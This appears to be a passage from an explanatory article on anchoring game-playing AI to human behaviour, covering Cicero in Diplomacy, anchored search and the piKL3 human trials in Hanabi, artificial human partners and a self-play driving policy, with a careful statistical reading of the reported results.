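The experts' detailed comments conflict badly. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another "very weak". One gave Diplodocus-High a low mark for cooperation because it seemed to fight on alone. Another praised its ability to cooperate in one game but complained that it picked fights with everyone in others. The experts saw different games, so it's hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from their tastes and how much from the games.

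They agreed more about DORA, and their complaints show how a missing convention affects play. One expert thought it misjudged what people were likely to do and didn't account for vindictiveness. In one game, it repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia wouldn't attack. Another noticed that it attacked too many players at once without allowing for them turning against it. BRBot's problem was that it signalled friendship to nearly everyone, sometimes with supports that helped other players at its own expense. This may have worked better on an imitation policy than on people.

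### How Cicero uses conversations

Full Diplomacy adds private conversations between every pair of players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a program that negotiates in English. Its anchor is an imitation model that takes Cicero's conversations as input along with the board, so a promise or threat changes the probabilities it assigns to actions.

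An imitation policy that reads messages is easy to trick. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of an opponent who thanks the program for agreeing to move its unit out of Paris, though it never agreed to. In the game records, people send such messages after real agreements, so the imitation policy may leave Paris even if that is a blunder.

Planning corrects this by weighing the conversation against the value of each action. Cicero picks the action with the highest

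u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is its expected final score, τ is the anchor and λ = 0.003. Suppose the false message makes the anchor give leaving Paris a probability of 95% and staying 5%. The anchor's preference is worth 0.003 × log 19, or about 0.009. Cicero therefore stays if staying raises its expected score by more than about 0.9 percentage points.

To predict the other players, Cicero uses values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3. At these values, the same 95% preference is worth anywhere from 0.3 to 88 percentage points. Some predicted players therefore do what the conversation implies even when another move would be much better for them, while others abandon it for a small gain. Cicero has no separate step for deciding whether a message is a lie. It raises λ in positions where the final score is hard to predict, because the researchers had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive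 to small differences in value there.

Private conversations complicate the equilibrium calculation because players shouldn't react to messages they haven't seen. If Cicero and Austria plan an attack on France, for example, France's predicted moves shouldn't depend on that conversation. Cicero therefore predicts each of its six opponents separately. It runs DiL-piKL between itself and that opponent, using only their shared conversation, and fills in the other five players' moves with a policy learned in self-play. It then combines the six predictions, adjusts them for the likelihood that other players are coordinating in secret, and chooses its own moves in response. This procedure uses anchored equilibria to predict people, but the final policies aren't an anchored equilibrium of the whole seven-player game.

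The self-play stage was also anchored, with λ = 0.03. Simulating conversations millions of times would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used an anchor that predicts all seven players' orders jointly. This anchor captures any correlation that alliances create between two players' orders in the human game records, even though it takes no messages as input.

### Cicero's results

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The league's players didn't know they were facing a program, and only one mentioned suspecting this in chat after a game.

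Cicero's score was very good, but the often-quoted claim that it more than doubled the human average should be read with a little care, because its six opponents share whatever part of the total score it doesn't get. Any player who averages over 25% therefore has more than twice the average of the rest.

We can't tell from these games how much the anchor contributed. In all 40 games, Cicero also used a language model that wrote messages to fit its plans, a value network from self-play, and filters, including a set of 16 classifiers, that removed nonsensical or damaging messages. To measure the anchor's effect, the researchers would have needed to enter a version without it, or with a different λ, in the same league. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* explains that further tests with people were impractical, so the researchers compared parts of the system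 in games between programs.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined how much of Cicero's success came from communication. The study covered two dozen more games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. It analysed the meaning of messages to separate communication from tactics. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, but the study's assessment of its cooperation was less favourable. A strong score in Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence that people and a program understood each other.

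### Anchored search in Hanabi

Hanabi, unlike Diplomacy, is fully cooperative. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and they try to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The team scores up to 25 points but gets 0 if it makes three mistakes.

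Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so experienced players give them extra meanings. A hint about one red card may also mean "play it now", but only if both partners know the convention. Self-play programs can develop excellent private conventions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites one method that averages 24.61 points when playing with copies of itself, and explains that such conventions often fail with other partners.

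Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website Board Game Arena, then added anchored search. For each legal action, the program repeatedly samples possible values for its own hidden cards and simulates the rest of the game with both players following the imitation policy. The average final score is u(a) in the anchored reply formula. Because the simulated partner doesn't search, this is anchored planning, as in chess, rather than an equilibrium calculation.

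The table shows how often the search matched people's choices and how well two copies of it scored when playing together. "Sampled" means players drew actions at random from their policies, and "likeliest" means they always took the most probable action. The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because payoffs go up to 25 instead of 1.

| λ | Top-choice accuracy | Score, sampled | Score, likeliest |
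|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 | 23.4 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| 10 | about the same as imitation | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| infinite (imitation) | 63.6% | 8.8 | 19.7 |

At λ = 10 and 20, accuracy was slightly higher than the imitation policy's, but the difference could easily be chance. As in Diplomacy, search improved strength. At λ = 10, it raised the score with sampled actions from 8.8 to 15.2 without reducing accuracy. Much of that gain came from avoiding rare blunders, which can reduce the team's score to zero. Always taking the most likely action also avoids many of these blunders, and search then added only 2.3 points.

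Unanchored search was much less human-like than search at λ = 0.5 and scored worse. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the network that predicts hidden cards became unreliable when play moved too far from the games it was trained on. An anchor can therefore improve performance by keeping a program in situations its other parts can handle.

### Hanabi with human partners

Good scores between copies don't guarantee good scores with people. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built a program called piKL3 for human partners, with an anchor at each of three steps:

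1. They generated 250,000 games with anchored search, drawing λ from values around 1, 2, 5 and 10, and trained a new model on them. The result imitates a range of players, from average to very strong, who still use human conventions.
2. They trained a reply to this model with a small penalty for departing from the original imitation policy. At λ = 0.1, an action that people choose 100 times as often as another gets a bonus of about 0.46 points, enough to settle close decisions in favour of the human habit.
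3. During play, they added a search anchored to the policy from the second step, with λ = 2, to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

The baseline for piKL3 is an unanchored best reply to the imitation policy. It averages 23.2 points with the imitation policy as its partner, so it seems to have little room for improvement.

In the first test, 56 people of varied skill each played one game with the baseline, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for over 500 hours. The partners were anonymous. Average scores were 16.7 with the baseline, 17.2 with piKL3 and 14.5 with the human experts, with standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.5. The baseline's drop from 23.2 to 16.7 shows how poorly an imitation policy can represent a varied group of people.

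The difference between the two programs is well within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues also conclude that piKL3 outperformed the human experts, but even this isn't certain. The gap is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if we treat the scores as independent. When the partner was one of the 14 testers who called themselves experts, the human experts scored 23.1 points, against 19.3 for piKL3 and 16.9 for the baseline. Experts know one another's conventions, and the programs had learned from a website that these experts tend not to use.

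The second test focused on experts, who alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games and earned $0.60 per point. They knew which program they were playing with.

| | Baseline | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.2 ± 0.6 | 22.2 ± 0.5 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0% | 31.9% ± 4.4% |

Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games, and call both strongly suggestive. These values match the standard errors only if the tests were one-sided, counting only differences in piKL3's favour. Two-sided tests give about 0.19 and 0.11. An extra point is valuable at this level, where improvement is hard, but the experiment doesn't establish that piKL3 is better. It also can't show which step helped, because Hu and colleagues couldn't collect enough games to test the steps separately.

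### Anchored stand-ins for people

Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built artificial Hanabi partners that are meant to play like people. They trained imitation policies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them by self-play with a KL penalty for deviating from the imitation policy. They report that these partners play better than pure imitation and still behave like the people in the data. Other researchers can preregister an experiment and test a program in 1,000 games with the partners, but they can't download the partners and train against them.

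These partners make comparisons repeatable, but a high score shows only that a program cooperates well with anchored policies. All the players in the data followed one community's family of conventions, although they combined them in different ways. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.4 points, while the Board Game Arena games in the earlier experiments averaged 15.9. A program that plays well with one community might do badly with the other. The challenge also separately tests how well programs predict moves in unseen human games, which helps distinguish skill at prediction from skill at cooperation.

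Driving also depends on shared conventions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trains a driving policy through 20 billion steps of self-play, with a penalty for departing from an anchor learned from human driving. The penalty applies in the situations the policy reaches during self-play, rather than those in the recordings of human driving. This can keep the policy close to human habits in unfamiliar situations, but only if the anchor's predictions are sensible there.

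Both the driving policy and Dizdarević and colleagues' partners use the forward divergence, KL(τ‖π), so neither method is designed to find a KL-anchored equilibrium as defined here. The forward penalty preserves more of the range of human actions, which suits an artificial partner that has to represent a whole community. But that range includes mistakes, and one bad enough action can make a Hanabi team lose all its points.
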